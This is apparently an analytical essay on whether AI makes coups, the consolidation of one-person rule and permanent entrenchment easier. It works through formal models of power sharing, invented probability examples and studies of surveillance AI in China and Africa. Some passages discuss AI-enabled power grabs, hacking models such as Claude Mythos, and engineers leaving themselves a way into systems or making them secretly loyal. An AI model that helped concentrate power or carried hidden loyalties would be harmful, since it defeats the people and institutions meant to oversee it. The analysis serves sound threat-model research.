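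The argument from exclusive access also assumes that the leading developer is far ahead of its rivals. Davidson and colleagues give a 40 percent chance that, in the four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. If so, a rival four months behind would have little hope of catching up. So far, the number of leading developers has not shrunk as they feared. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI led in April 2025 and still make the strongest public models in December 2026. But the leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so public rankings are a poor guide to how far ahead the leader is.

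Armies adopt new weapons slowly, and they have good reason to be careful with ones that could turn on the government. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition between great powers will speed up adoption, that a coup needs only part of the army, and that a secret build-up needs none of it. The argument about a secret build-up depends heavily on AI far more advanced than today's. The first two are more persuasive, but a partly automated army still has human commanders with troops of their own. A plotter with a few thousand loyal robots would have to convince those commanders that resistance was pointless. If adoption is slow, plotters therefore still face Singh's problem, though robots give them a new way to look unbeatable.

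A coup in one country also leaves other countries free, and Davidson and colleagues accept that those countries could prevent the coup leader from making that control permanent. They reply that the country with the best AI might come to dominate the rest. Davidson told Filan that a dictator would be more likely to try this than a democratic United States, where many groups with power value trade and allies. But dominating other countries is a further task that comes after taking power at home, and the coup's success does not depend on it.

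### Do hacking models shrink the plot?

In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks and discover and exploit software flaws without human help. Some writers on AI governance concluded that coups had become easier, because a handful of people with such a model could do damage that used to take a large team of specialists.

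This brings a coup by hacking closer, but it doesn't supply the autonomous weapons that such a coup depends on. Davidson and colleagues observe that armies are already vulnerable to cyberattack, but that this doesn't yet enable a coup because too few of their weapons can act on their own. Until that changes, hackers who disable an army's systems still can't occupy a parliament. Hacking also doesn't address a shortage of active plotters in a case like Ghana in 1981, where ten were enough. Coups need everyone else to stand aside, and a cyberattack helps with that only if it changes what officers expect, perhaps by cutting off a president's phone or forging messages between commanders. Even then, the plotters would probably need someone armed outside the palace when the commanders check.

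The argument about secrecy is stronger. Every specialist a plotter recruits might reveal the plot, so a model that replaces nine hackers on a team of ten removes nine possible informers.

Who has the model also matters. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to its own staff and a few customers, then gave access to companies including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses. This gave defenders a head start, but it left a private company to decide who could prepare for an attack. Rival and openly available models will probably catch up, which would allow many more small groups to cause disruption. For a coup, the period before they catch up is more dangerous. A government would have any widely available model that outsiders used, and far more computers to run it on, but it might lack an unreleased model that company insiders could use.

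## Does AI make it easier for a new ruler to stop sharing power with allies?

Allies who help a ruler seize power want a share of it afterward. Insiders like these carry out about two thirds of the forced removals of dictators, so a new ruler has good reason to want to govern without them. Whether AI makes that easier depends on what forces rulers to share power.

### How a ruler outgrows the allies

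The best-known explanation of how dictators share power with allies is a mathematical model in Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009). In the model, a dictator governs with a ruling coalition of allies, and each side holds some of the state's power, such as troops, ministries and money. They may agree on how to divide it, but no court can hold the dictator to the agreement, so the allies can only threaten to remove the dictator by force.

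The model resembles a series of rounds. In each round, the ruler decides whether to grab more than the agreed share of power, perhaps by taking direct command of a regiment or putting a cousin in charge of the treasury. The allies see only unreliable signs of this. For example, the ruler may have dismissed a minister for incompetence or just to remove an obstacle. The allies then decide whether to rebel. If they rebel and win, the ruler loses power. If they don't rebel against a real grab, the ruler enters the next round stronger, and a later rebellion is less likely to succeed.

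Two kinds of regime can result. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still credibly threaten a coup, so the ruler has to keep them reasonably content and may be overthrown if they become too suspicious. In an established autocracy, the ruler has gained so much power that the former partners can no longer credibly threaten a coup and are in effect employees. Personalization is the process by which a contested autocracy becomes an established one.

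According to *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016), a ruler can stop sharing power with allies because the allies have imperfect information about what the ruler does and nobody can make binding promises. Allies who saw every power grab could punish the first one while they were still strong, and they wouldn't need to watch if the ruler could make a binding promise to stop.

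### A simplified example

The following figures are invented, and the arithmetic is much simpler than Svolik's. Score each outcome by what it is worth to the allies, with 0 for letting a grab pass. A successful rebellion gains them 1. A failed one costs them 3, since they may go to prison or die. If a rebellion succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

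This is above zero only when *p* is greater than 75 percent.

Suppose a rebellion by the allies starts with an 85 percent chance of success. Rebelling against a grab is then worth 0.40, so the ruler has reason to be careful. The ruler takes a little more power anyway, and the allies do nothing because they aren't sure what happened. The chance of success falls to 80 percent, and rebelling is worth 0.20. Another unpunished grab lowers the chance by only six more percentage points, to 74 percent, but rebelling is then worth −0.04. This ends deterrence, because from then on the allies won't rebel even if they catch the ruler in the act.

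Doubt about whether the ruler has cheated hurts the allies well before that point. Suppose living under a ruler who keeps the bargain is worth 0.5 to them, so that rebelling against one is a mistake. If they assign probability *q* to the ruler having cheated, waiting is worth 0.5 × (1 − *q*). With an 85 percent chance of success, they should rebel once *q* is above 20 percent, but with an 80 percent chance, *q* must be above 60 percent. Each unpunished grab that lowers their chance of success therefore also means they must be surer the ruler has cheated before they rebel.

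Rebellion is worthwhile for allies when its probability of success, *p*, exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is their gain from success and *L* is their loss from failure. A ruler can therefore deter rebellion by lowering *p*, or by reducing *G* or raising *L*, and so stop sharing power without fear of revolt. AI could plausibly change both the odds and the stakes in the ruler's favor.

### Why strong allies often do nothing

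The example treats the allies as one person. Real allies have to act separately, and dictators have sidelined colleagues who together were strong enough to stop them. In Indonesia, Suharto reduced the army from an equal partner to a tool of the presidency. Vladimir Putin at first faced oligarchs, security officials and technocrats from Boris Yeltsin's time, and gradually neutralised them all.

One reason is free riding. Everyone in the coalition is safer if somebody restrains the ruler, but whoever does it takes the risk. Suppose that any one of *N* insiders could stop a grab alone, at a personal cost *c*, and that each of them gains *b* if anyone does. A sole insider will act whenever *b* is greater than *c*. With several, each may hope that another will go first. If they all behave alike and each is indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that all the others stay passive must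 equal *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts at all is then

(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

If an insider's losses from resisting are half the gains, the chance that nobody resists is 25 percent with two insiders, 35 percent with three, and 46 percent with ten. Adding strong insiders therefore makes the coalition less likely to resist.

The record of coup attempts since 1946 is consistent with free riding among insiders, where each group leaves it to the other to remove the leader. Officers attempt fewer coups that replace the leader but keep the regime when the ruling party is strong, and party officials attempt fewer when the army is strong. Party officials become somewhat more likely to act when the army relies heavily on armoured vehicles. These vehicles are poorly suited to a surprise attack in a capital, so party officials presumably can't count on the officers to act for them. But insiders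 may also hold back because they fear that a rival faction would side with the leader, and it is hard to distinguish that fear from free riding using the coup record.

Fear of being eliminated next can also hold a coalition together. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which each member of a regime has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more combined power than the rest can eliminate them, but its members can't promise to spare one another afterwards. If the members have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weakest combine to eliminate the strongest, since their total is 12. They then stop, because if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the two could eliminate the weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with the elimination of Lavrentiy Beria by the rest of the Soviet Politburo after Stalin's death.

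Suppose a ruler with power 20, who stands for Stalin, joins the group. The other four have 22 between them, enough to remove the ruler. But the member with 10 won't help them, because that member would be the next to be removed. No one will help the ruler purge the others either, for fear of being purged next. So all five stay in place, although none trusts the others.

### Measuring personalization

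Geddes, Wright and Frantz measure how far a dictator has escaped the coalition's control by recording eight yes-or-no facts about each dictatorship in each year. Four concern the armed forces: whether the dictator personally controls the security services, has created a paramilitary force outside the normal chain of command, promotes officers for loyalty, and imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a reasonably fair trial. The other four concern civilian politics: whether the dictator has founded a new party, picks the members of the party's executive committee, uses that committee as a rubber stamp, and controls appointments to high office.

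They combine the answers with item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers when some questions are harder than others. The probability that a regime shows trait *i* is

P(*i*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵢ(*θ* − *b*ᵢ)))

Here *θ* is the regime's unobserved degree of personalism, *b*ᵢ is the level of personalism above which a regime is more likely than not to have the trait, and *a*ᵢ reflects how sharply the trait separates more personalist regimes from less personalist ones. The researchers rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

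The index can change from year to year, which makes it better suited to studying personalization than a fixed label such as "military regime", though it changes little during most dictators' time in office. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) also argue for treating personalization as a gradual process, which can occur in democracies as well as dictatorships and need not end in personalist rule.

Different measures also classify different rulers as personalist. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six measures and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.46 among autocracies. All six classify Pinochet's Chile as personalist at some stage, but they differ on China under Mao and on Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. Gehlbach said in a Harris School of Public Policy announcement (2025) that the dangers of personal rule have been apparent since Machiavelli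 and that scholars can now measure them, but with correlations this low, their choice of measure matters a good deal.

AI raises a more specific difficulty, because a ruler might change whose orders the army's software accepts without purging an officer, founding a party or creating a paramilitary force. If the people coding the data heard about this, they would probably count it as taking personal control of the security services, but the other seven answers could stay the same.

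### What AI changes in the bargain

An officer's threat to rebel carries weight because troops will follow the officer and the ruler needs someone to command them. Machines that obey the ruler weaken both of these advantages. In the example, buying enough machines might reduce the chance of a successful rebellion from 85 to 70 percent in one step, rather than through a series of small power grabs. In Acemoglu's model, machines with a power of 3 would raise the ruler's power from 20 to 23, more than the other four's combined 22. That modest addition would let the ruler eliminate all four without help.

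A minister who runs the tax office can slow down collection, and a ruler who dismisses the minister risks losing the people who know how the office works. If AI did the office's work, the dismissal would be much less risky. If AI could also repress opponents, the ruler would not have to rely on the army to do it. Gehlbach and colleagues cite models in which an army that carries out repression gains the ability to demand concessions and perhaps to overthrow the government.

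Automation also reduces what most rebels stand to gain, because whoever wins inherits the machines and the rest would be exchanging one unchecked ruler for another. If that halves their gain from 1 to 0.5, the chance of success they need to justify rebelling rises from 75 to about 86 percent, so the 85 percent chance they started with is no longer enough. The exception is the person who expects to take command of the machines, who has more reason to attempt a coup because the prize is larger than before.

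Allies who think ahead should therefore resist when the ruler orders the machines. If they can see that the purchase will lower their chances from 85 to 70 percent, they should threaten to rebel while rebelling is still worth 0.40, or insist on sharing command. To avoid this, the ruler has to proceed slowly or find a justification the allies accept, such as the commander-in-chief's traditional control over weapons.

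Surveillance of insiders may matter as much as the machines. Officers already take a risk when they sound one another out, and a system that reads messages, follows movements and flags unusual meetings increases that risk. In the free-rider example, if surveillance raises the expected loss from acting from half of the gain to four fifths, the chance that all ten insiders stay passive rises from 46 to 78 percent. The ruler doesn't have to catch many plotters for this to work, as long as insiders believe they might be caught.

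AI could also make a ruler's power grabs either harder or easier for allies to detect. Suppose that the ruler needs two grabs, the first lowering the allies' chances of winning a rebellion from 85 to 80 percent and the second to 74 percent. Suppose also that the allies rebel whenever they detect a grab, and that a failed rebellion leaves the ruler free to carry on. If they detect each grab with a probability of 30 percent, the ruler's chance of completing both is (1 − 0.30 × 0.85) × (1 − 0.30 × 0.80), or about 57 percent. If changes to software are harder to notice than the transfer of a regiment, and detection falls to 10 percent, the ruler's chance rises to 84 percent. But if the army, the party and the treasury each held a tamper-proof log of who may command the machines, detection might rise to 60 percent, and the ruler's chance would fall to 25 percent. Whether a regime keeps such logs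 depends on who has more power when it installs the system, and straight after a seizure the allies may still be strong enough to insist on them.

### Loyal subordinates and bad information

Dictators often accept poor advice in exchange for safety. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write in *Authoritarian Institutions* that dictators end up, almost as a rule, in an "informational vacuum", surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. Ministries, intelligence services and advisory bodies that should gather information fail to do so, and in many dictatorships their structure prevents it.

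A ruler faces a trade-off between loyalty and competence because capable lieutenants are more dangerous. They can better judge whether a conspiracy will succeed, and so when to join one. A good general also has better prospects under the next ruler than a bad general does, while mediocre people who owe everything to the current ruler have nowhere else to go. According to Blattman and colleagues, a ruler who favours loyalty over competence may make ill-conceived investments, or invade a neighbour after badly misjudging how hard it would resist.

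An AI adviser could weaken this trade-off. It could provide expert analysis of the budget or the border without trying to take the ruler's job, provided it kept to the goals it was given. It could check governors' reports against satellite images, electricity use and bank transfers, so the ruler would no longer have to rely on the governors' honesty. Better information would also make the ruler better at personalization. In the worked example, the dangerous mistake is to grab power when the allies are already suspicious, and a ruler who knew what they suspected could wait.

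This advantage is easy to overestimate, though. Much of what a ruler needs to know is in the heads of people who still have reason to hide it. A general who would exaggerate the number of working tanks in a letter will do the same in a database. The officials who buy and adjust the system have the same motives as those who used to write the briefings, and they may prefer a system that leaves out bad news. Cameras and sensors help most with things one can count. They help much less with predicting what the head of the bodyguard would do on the night of a coup, which is probably what a dictator cares about most.

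### Xi Jinping and China's AI companies

AI might also help a ruler by creating new allies. José Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University who studies how dictators adapt when the source of a country's wealth changes, suggests in a July 2026 interview that this could be happening in China (*Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire 2026). His book is about economic liberalisation, and he argues in it that leaders with strong elites often repress outsiders to reassure insiders who feel threatened by reform. His more general argument, which bears on AI, is that a new source of wealth or influence lets a leader bring in new supporters and weaken the established ones.

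Kaire points to signs that Xi is bringing the AI sector under central control. One of Xi's closest allies heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which oversees the sector. The state has promoted AI companies that follow priorities associated with Xi and disciplined more independent technology entrepreneurs. If the people who prosper in the sector owe their success to Xi personally, they could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with the older elites. Kaire says nobody knows yet how large this effect is, and he only suspects that it fits the pattern in his book.

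Dictators have used similar methods before. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* presents evidence that rulers from less professional armies are more likely to organise parties to support them, and that creating such a party tends to reduce coups. In *Institutions as Signals*, Timoneda argues that dictators enlarge the ruling coalition when they are weak, to dilute the power of potential plotters. Free riding would help these dictators, since each member of a larger coalition has more colleagues to leave the plotting to.

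A party or a larger coalition gives a ruler supporters who can fill a square, staff an office or vote in a committee. The founder of an AI company can provide few such supporters, at least while the army and the Communist Party still depend on people. In China, Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, several years before the current AI boom, and Blattman and colleagues already describe him as having systematically dismantled institutional checks. AI can't have caused Xi's consolidation of power before the boom, though it may make it harder to undo.

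There is little direct evidence that AI speeds up personalization. Félix, Duarte and colleagues report in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era* that public spending on AI is rising in autocracies and that AI use is associated with less social unrest. The finding on unrest concerns the wider population, not the ruling coalition, and they say no theory yet ties such results together. Kaire's suggestion is an informed interpretation of one country. The rest of the case is mostly inference from models designed for regimes that rely on officers and party officials.

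Research on other windfalls gives some indirect evidence, because money that reaches a ruler without the allies' cooperation should have a similar effect. Oil seems to be associated with more personalist rule. Foreign aid, which also goes largely to the government, has no clear relation to the eight-item index overall, but a sizeable increase in aid is associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the likelihood that a dictator has a paramilitary unit for personal protection. If AI worked like aid, rulers would probably use it first to build a loyal guard, with little visible change elsewhere. But advanced AI might also do an officer's job, which aid can't, so the comparison may understate its effect.

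### New insiders

A ruler who replaces officers with machines still needs people to build, supply and command the machines. The argument that a repressive army can demand concessions also applies to these people.

AI engineers have the most immediate leverage, because they can refuse to fix a fault, leave themselves a way into the system, or make it secretly loyal to someone other than the ruler. Chip suppliers' leverage takes longer to work. Chips already in the country's data centres keep working for years, so a supplier who stops deliveries can delay the next generation of systems but can't switch off the present one. If the supplier is foreign, the ruler has replaced some dependence on domestic allies with dependence on another state.

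The security chief who holds the command codes is the most dangerous of them. In the earlier regime with members of power 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, machines worth 3 would free the ruler from the coalition if they answered to the ruler. If they answer to a new security chief instead, the coalition gains a member, the ruler's 20 faces 25, and the ruler is no closer to governing alone. Together the ruler and the chief have 23 against 22, so they could eliminate everyone else. But the chief has good reason to refuse, because the chief would then face the ruler alone, 3 against 20.

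Owners of AI companies who back a seizure of power have a similar reason for caution. Egorov and Sonin describe an argument, drawn from the transition from socialism to markets, that oligarchs will choose a weak dictator even when a strong one would govern better, because a strong one could take their property. An owner who followed this logic would let the new ruler use the company's AI systems but would keep control of them.

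It's less clear that these engineers and commanders would restrain a ruler as effectively as officers have. They have no troops, and there may be only a few dozen who matter, which makes them easy to watch and to pay. But their small number also works against the ruler, because an engineer who knows that only two others could stop the system has less excuse to wait for someone else to act than a colonel with fifty peers. The best response is to divide authority so that no single engineer or commander can turn the machines against the ruler. A revolt would then again require several people to trust one another under surveillance.

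The answer probably depends mostly on how long the ruler needs the new insiders. If AI also took over maintenance and development, the engineers would lose their leverage, much as the officers did before them. As of late 2026, AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. For now, then, a ruler who relied on AI would still depend on other people, though on a smaller group than before.

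### The economic cost of ruling alone

A ruler who stops sharing power with allies may also end up with a poorer country. Blattman and colleagues compared democracies, personalist autocracies and institutionalized autocracies. In the last group, a party, an army or a legislature limits the leader, as in Mexico under its long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party. Between 1961 and 2010, average annual growth was 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes a country 64 percent richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

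Those averages mix the effect of the regime with everything else that differs between, say, Singapore and Zaire. The main analysis therefore follows each country over time, using the equation

*y*(*c*,*t*) = *β*_A *A*(*c*,*t*) + *β*_P *P*(*c*,*t*) + four earlier years of *y* + country effect + year effect + error

Here *y* is the logarithm of income per person in country *c* and year *t*. *A* is 1 for any autocracy and *P* is 1 only for a personalist one, so *β*_P is the difference between personalist and institutionalized autocracies. The country effect controls for lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect controls for worldwide shocks. The equation includes earlier incomes because regimes often change during a slump, and the new regime could otherwise appear to have caused it.

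| How the researchers identify personalist rule | Estimated difference in income in the first year | Standard error | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's control of offices and freedom from army and party | −0.99% | 0.34 | Yes |
| Geddes and colleagues' categories of regime | −0.64% | 0.44 | No |
| Geddes and colleagues' eight-item index | +0.12% | 0.34 | No |
| Institutional limits on the chief executive | +0.06% | 0.28 | No |
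| Experts' ratings of power concentrated in the executive | +0.23% | 0.39 | No |
| Branches of government able to veto policy | −0.86% | 0.31 | Yes |

The penalty is clear for only two of the six measures, and it disappears for the index designed to track personalization most closely. The more robust result is that institutionalized autocracies never did significantly worse than democracies, and wherever autocracies appeared to do worse in these comparisons, personalist regimes accounted for the difference. Even the clear estimates are causal only if, after accounting for past income, nothing else that affects income changed along with the regime. That is a strong assumption for events like coups and purges.

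Blattman and colleagues looked for the reasons, and their findings again depend on the measure. By the first measure in the table, personalist regimes have less private investment and more riots. By the count of branches able to veto policy, they have lower school enrolment, higher child mortality and more civil war. The lower investment fits an older argument that businesspeople invest less when no party or legislature can stop the ruler from taking what they build.

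AI could reduce some of these drawbacks. Better information might prevent a few disastrous projects, and cheap AI tutors or doctors might make up for neglected schools and clinics if the ruler cared to provide them. But AI would do nothing to reassure investors, because a ruler whom no ally can restrain can confiscate a data centre, and an AI industry requires enormous investment in assets that their owners can't move abroad. A state that paid for everything itself could avoid this problem, but it would have to do without private capital.

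The penalty is unlikely to deter anyone from trying. A loss of 1 percent of income in the first year is small compared with the danger of a coup, and citizens bear most of it. The penalty matters more over decades and for a ruler who still has foreign rivals, because a rival whose economy grows one percentage point faster each year gains resources that the ruler will eventually have to match.

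## Why might AI matter more for holding power than for taking it?

Coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded about half the time, so AI could at most double their success rate. No one has ever made power permanent, so the chance of doing that starts near zero and could grow many times over. This is the simplest argument that AI matters more for holding power than for taking it. A formula makes it exact:

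P(permanent control) = P(seizure) × P(consolidation | seizure) × P(entrenchment | consolidation)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the chance that a group that has seized power then consolidates it. Since no probability can exceed 1, a term equal to *p* can grow by a factor of at most 1/*p*.

In an invented example without advanced AI, a coup attempt has a 50 percent chance of seizing the state, a group that seizes it has a 25 percent chance of consolidating power, and a consolidated regime has a 0.1 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. The chance that an attempt leads to permanent control is then 1 in 8,000. That chance would rise to 1 in 4,000 if AI made every attempted seizure succeed, or to 1 in 2,000 if AI instead made every consolidation succeed. If AI raised only the chance of entrenchment, from 0.1 to 10 percent, the chance of permanent control would rise to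 1 in 80, even though nine in ten consolidated regimes would still eventually fall.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows which term has room to grow, not whether AI would raise it. Doubling any of the three terms doubles the product, so if AI doubled the success rate of coups and did nothing for entrenchment, it would matter more for taking power. Raising one term can also lower another. If AI let twelve people seize a capital that once took a broad conspiracy to seize, the new rulers might have too few allies to run the country, which would lower their chance of consolidating power.

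### Do coups really succeed half the time?

Powell and Thyne count 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. The success rate was close to half in most regions, from 46 percent in the Middle East to 56 percent in Asia. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54 percent.

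Recent coup attempts have succeeded more often, including twelve of the last eighteen in Powell and Thyne's data. In Africa, eleven coups succeeded and five failed between 2020 and the end of 2025, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. If about two thirds of attempts already succeed, AI could raise the first term by at most half.

These rates leave out plots that were never carried out. The Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies, and including them lowers the success rate to 41 percent. Powell and Thyne have a good reason to exclude plots, since governments often invent them to justify repression. But many real plots must have collapsed without leaving any record. A plot's chance of success, measured from the first secret conversation, is probably well below half. AI would help plotters most at this early stage, if it replaced people who might inform on them.

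### Countries where almost nobody tries

The stronger objection is that the figure of one half applies only once an attempt has begun. The first term is really a product of its own:

P(seizure) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

In established democracies, the chance of a coup attempt is very small. Powell and Thyne found twelve attempts in Europe in sixty-one years, four of them successful. If Europe had about thirty countries for most of that time, each country had roughly one attempt every 150 years. Some of the twelve, such as the Soviet attempt of 1991, were not in democracies.

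The statistical study *coups and regimes* argues that the expected outcome of a coup strongly influences whether anyone attempts one. If so, the recorded success rate comes mostly from places where plotters thought their chances were good, and it is a poor guide to how a coup attempt would go in a country like Canada.

The table compares a coup already under way in a fragile state with the next twenty years in an established democracy, where the chance of an attempt is 2 percent, an invented figure. The factors in brackets are the most that each term could be multiplied by.

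| Term | Coup under way in a fragile state | Established democracy over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 50% (×2) | 1% (×100) |
| Consolidation given seizure | 25% (×4) | 25% (×4) |
| Entrenchment given consolidation | 0.1% (×1,000) | 0.1% (×1,000) |
| Permanent control | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

Suppose AI made attempts to seize power in the democracy ten times as likely and raised their success rate from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of seizure would grow fifteenfold. Entrenchment would still have more room to grow, but the increase in the chance of seizure would be too large to ignore. Some of the countries that build the most advanced AI are established democracies, so the simple argument is weakest for some of the places where an AI-enabled power grab would have the largest consequences.

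The terms also affect each other through incentives. Power that is easier to keep is more worth taking, so better prospects of consolidation should encourage more attempts. But tools that help a ruler hold power also help the current government defend itself, so AI that favours whoever is in office would make coups by outsiders harder and self-coups easier.

### How often do citizens bring down a regime?

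Much research on AI and dictatorship concerns ordinary citizens. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) follows Svolik in dividing the threats to a dictatorship into revolutions and palace coups. Governments respond to both by repressing people or buying them off. Surveillance makes both responses more precise, and the paper cites evidence that governments with better surveillance can reduce the risk of revolt by the same amount while spending less on the public.

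In Svolik's data, uprisings and public pressure to democratise together account for only about a fifth of the forced exits with a known cause. Suppose a ruler faces a 5 percent chance of removal each year, and AI eliminates this fifth of the risk while leaving every other threat unchanged. The annual risk falls to 4 percent, and the chance of lasting fifty years rises from 8 to 13 percent. The ruler is meaningfully safer, but the chance of permanent entrenchment is still close to zero because many other things can end the regime.

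The calculation probably understates what a ruler gains from a quiet population, because crowds also set off coups. In Madagascar in 2025, allAfrica reports, a mass uprising led an elite army unit to oust President Andry Rajoelina and install a colonel. A data set that records this only as a coup omits the crowds' role. Revolt is also a greater threat to rulers who have already dealt with their colleagues. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's study of non-monarchic dictatorships between 1992 and 2019, revolts ousted more of the longest-serving rulers than coups did.

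### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI reduces protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, the level of local government below the province. The paper combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies, drawn from a government database of nearly three million purchasing contracts.

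Local police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs.

This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. If troubled places buy the most AI, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which no police department controls. From eighteen weather measurements, together with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, a statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then asked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already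 had more AI:

Unrest(*i*,*t*) = *β*₁ AI(*i*,*t*−1) + *β*₂ W(*i*,*t*) + *β*₃ W(*i*,*t*) × AI(*i*,*t*−1) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

Here *i* is the prefecture, *t* is the quarter, AI is the stock of police AI at the end of the previous quarter, and W is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts. In the first version of the analysis, *β*₂ is 0.92 and the key coefficient, *β*₃, is −0.23, so one standard deviation more police AI cuts the effect of the weather by a quarter. Where the police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that the result doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

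The estimated reduction is a quarter, but given the standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Because the stock of AI, unlike the weather, is not random, some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. And if surveillance in one city pushed protesters into the next, the comparison would overstate the effect on the country as a whole.

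Most of these events were also local disputes that posed no threat to the Communist Party's rule. Beraja and colleagues write that AI "entrenches the regime", but they add in a footnote that they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI yet. Their finding that AI reduces local unrest is good evidence about one tool of consolidation, but not evidence of entrenchment.

Their study also found that companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years, including commercial products, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control protest may therefore help companies develop better AI for that purpose, both for itself and for other governments.

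### Who buys surveillance, and does it keep them in power?

Governments around the world buy these systems. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. Among the hundred largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18 import deals each, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5, so buying surveillance AI doesn't mark a country as a dictatorship. But the autocracies and weak democracies bought more of it than their imports of other advanced technology would predict, and they were especially likely to buy it from China in years of unrest. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

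These purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. Rulers may have used the surveillance to consolidate power. They may also have responded to protests by buying cameras, jailing journalists and packing the courts, in which case the cameras contributed little to the decline.

The effect of AI surveillance in Africa is also hard to measure. Bencherif, in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, reports on a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, which found that eleven African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. The researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduced crime, and found them clustered where opposition parties organise and where protests have taken place. The location of the cameras is good evidence of what governments want from them. Bencherif argues that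 the cameras also deter protest, because people who know they are being watched stay at home. This is hard to check without something like the Chinese weather data, because a protest that never formed leaves no record.

Many people have protested anyway. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* describes how young Kenyans used phones, hashtags and livestreams to organise the mass protests of 2024 and 2025. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters wore masks and shone lasers at cameras, according to the Journal of Democracy, although police reportedly still used AI to identify and arrest some of them.

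Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as surveillance has expanded. This is consistent with the weather study, because surveillance could prevent a quarter of the protests that would otherwise happen while unpaid wages and seized land cause more new protests than it prevents. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may well be suppressing some dissent. But a ruler's safety depends on how much unrest remains, so preventing a quarter of it helps little if the total keeps growing.

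Carrozza and colleagues think AI does more for governments that are becoming autocratic than for established dictatorships. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and informants before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy some of the same surveillance capability ready-made. If Carrozza and colleagues are right, the surveillance AI available so far mainly raises the chance of consolidation, the second term of the formula.

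*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) suggests that a group that seized power in a democracy could inherit much of the machinery it would need to hold it, perhaps without having to buy anything. The paper examines six AI systems, used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It finds features that could help an authoritarian government in democracies and autocracies alike, such as centralised personal data and human oversight that exists mainly on paper. The study covers how officials design and use these systems and doesn't measure how long governments last.

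None of this work shows that AI makes regimes last longer, and such evidence may take a long time to gather. Suppose researchers followed sixty autocracies for ten years, half of them with advanced surveillance, and regimes without it failed at a rate of 4 percent a year. They would expect about twelve failures among the thirty without it. If surveillance cut the failure rate by a quarter, they would expect about nine among the other thirty, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would also have to account for troubled regimes buying more surveillance, which would make it look less effective than it is.

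### Rulers who no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers

Surveillance makes it harder for citizens to act together. A more far-reaching argument is that AI could leave them with no leverage even if they did.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why ruling elites agreed to share power. Rulers needed large armies, and they found it easier to raise them when they gave political rights to the people they asked to fight. Most European laws granting universal suffrage date from around major wars. Wars also cost money, and citizens asked for the vote in return for higher taxes. Industry then needed educated workers, which gave elites a reason to pay for schools and gave workers more bargaining power. Automated armies and factories would weaken all of these reasons for sharing power.

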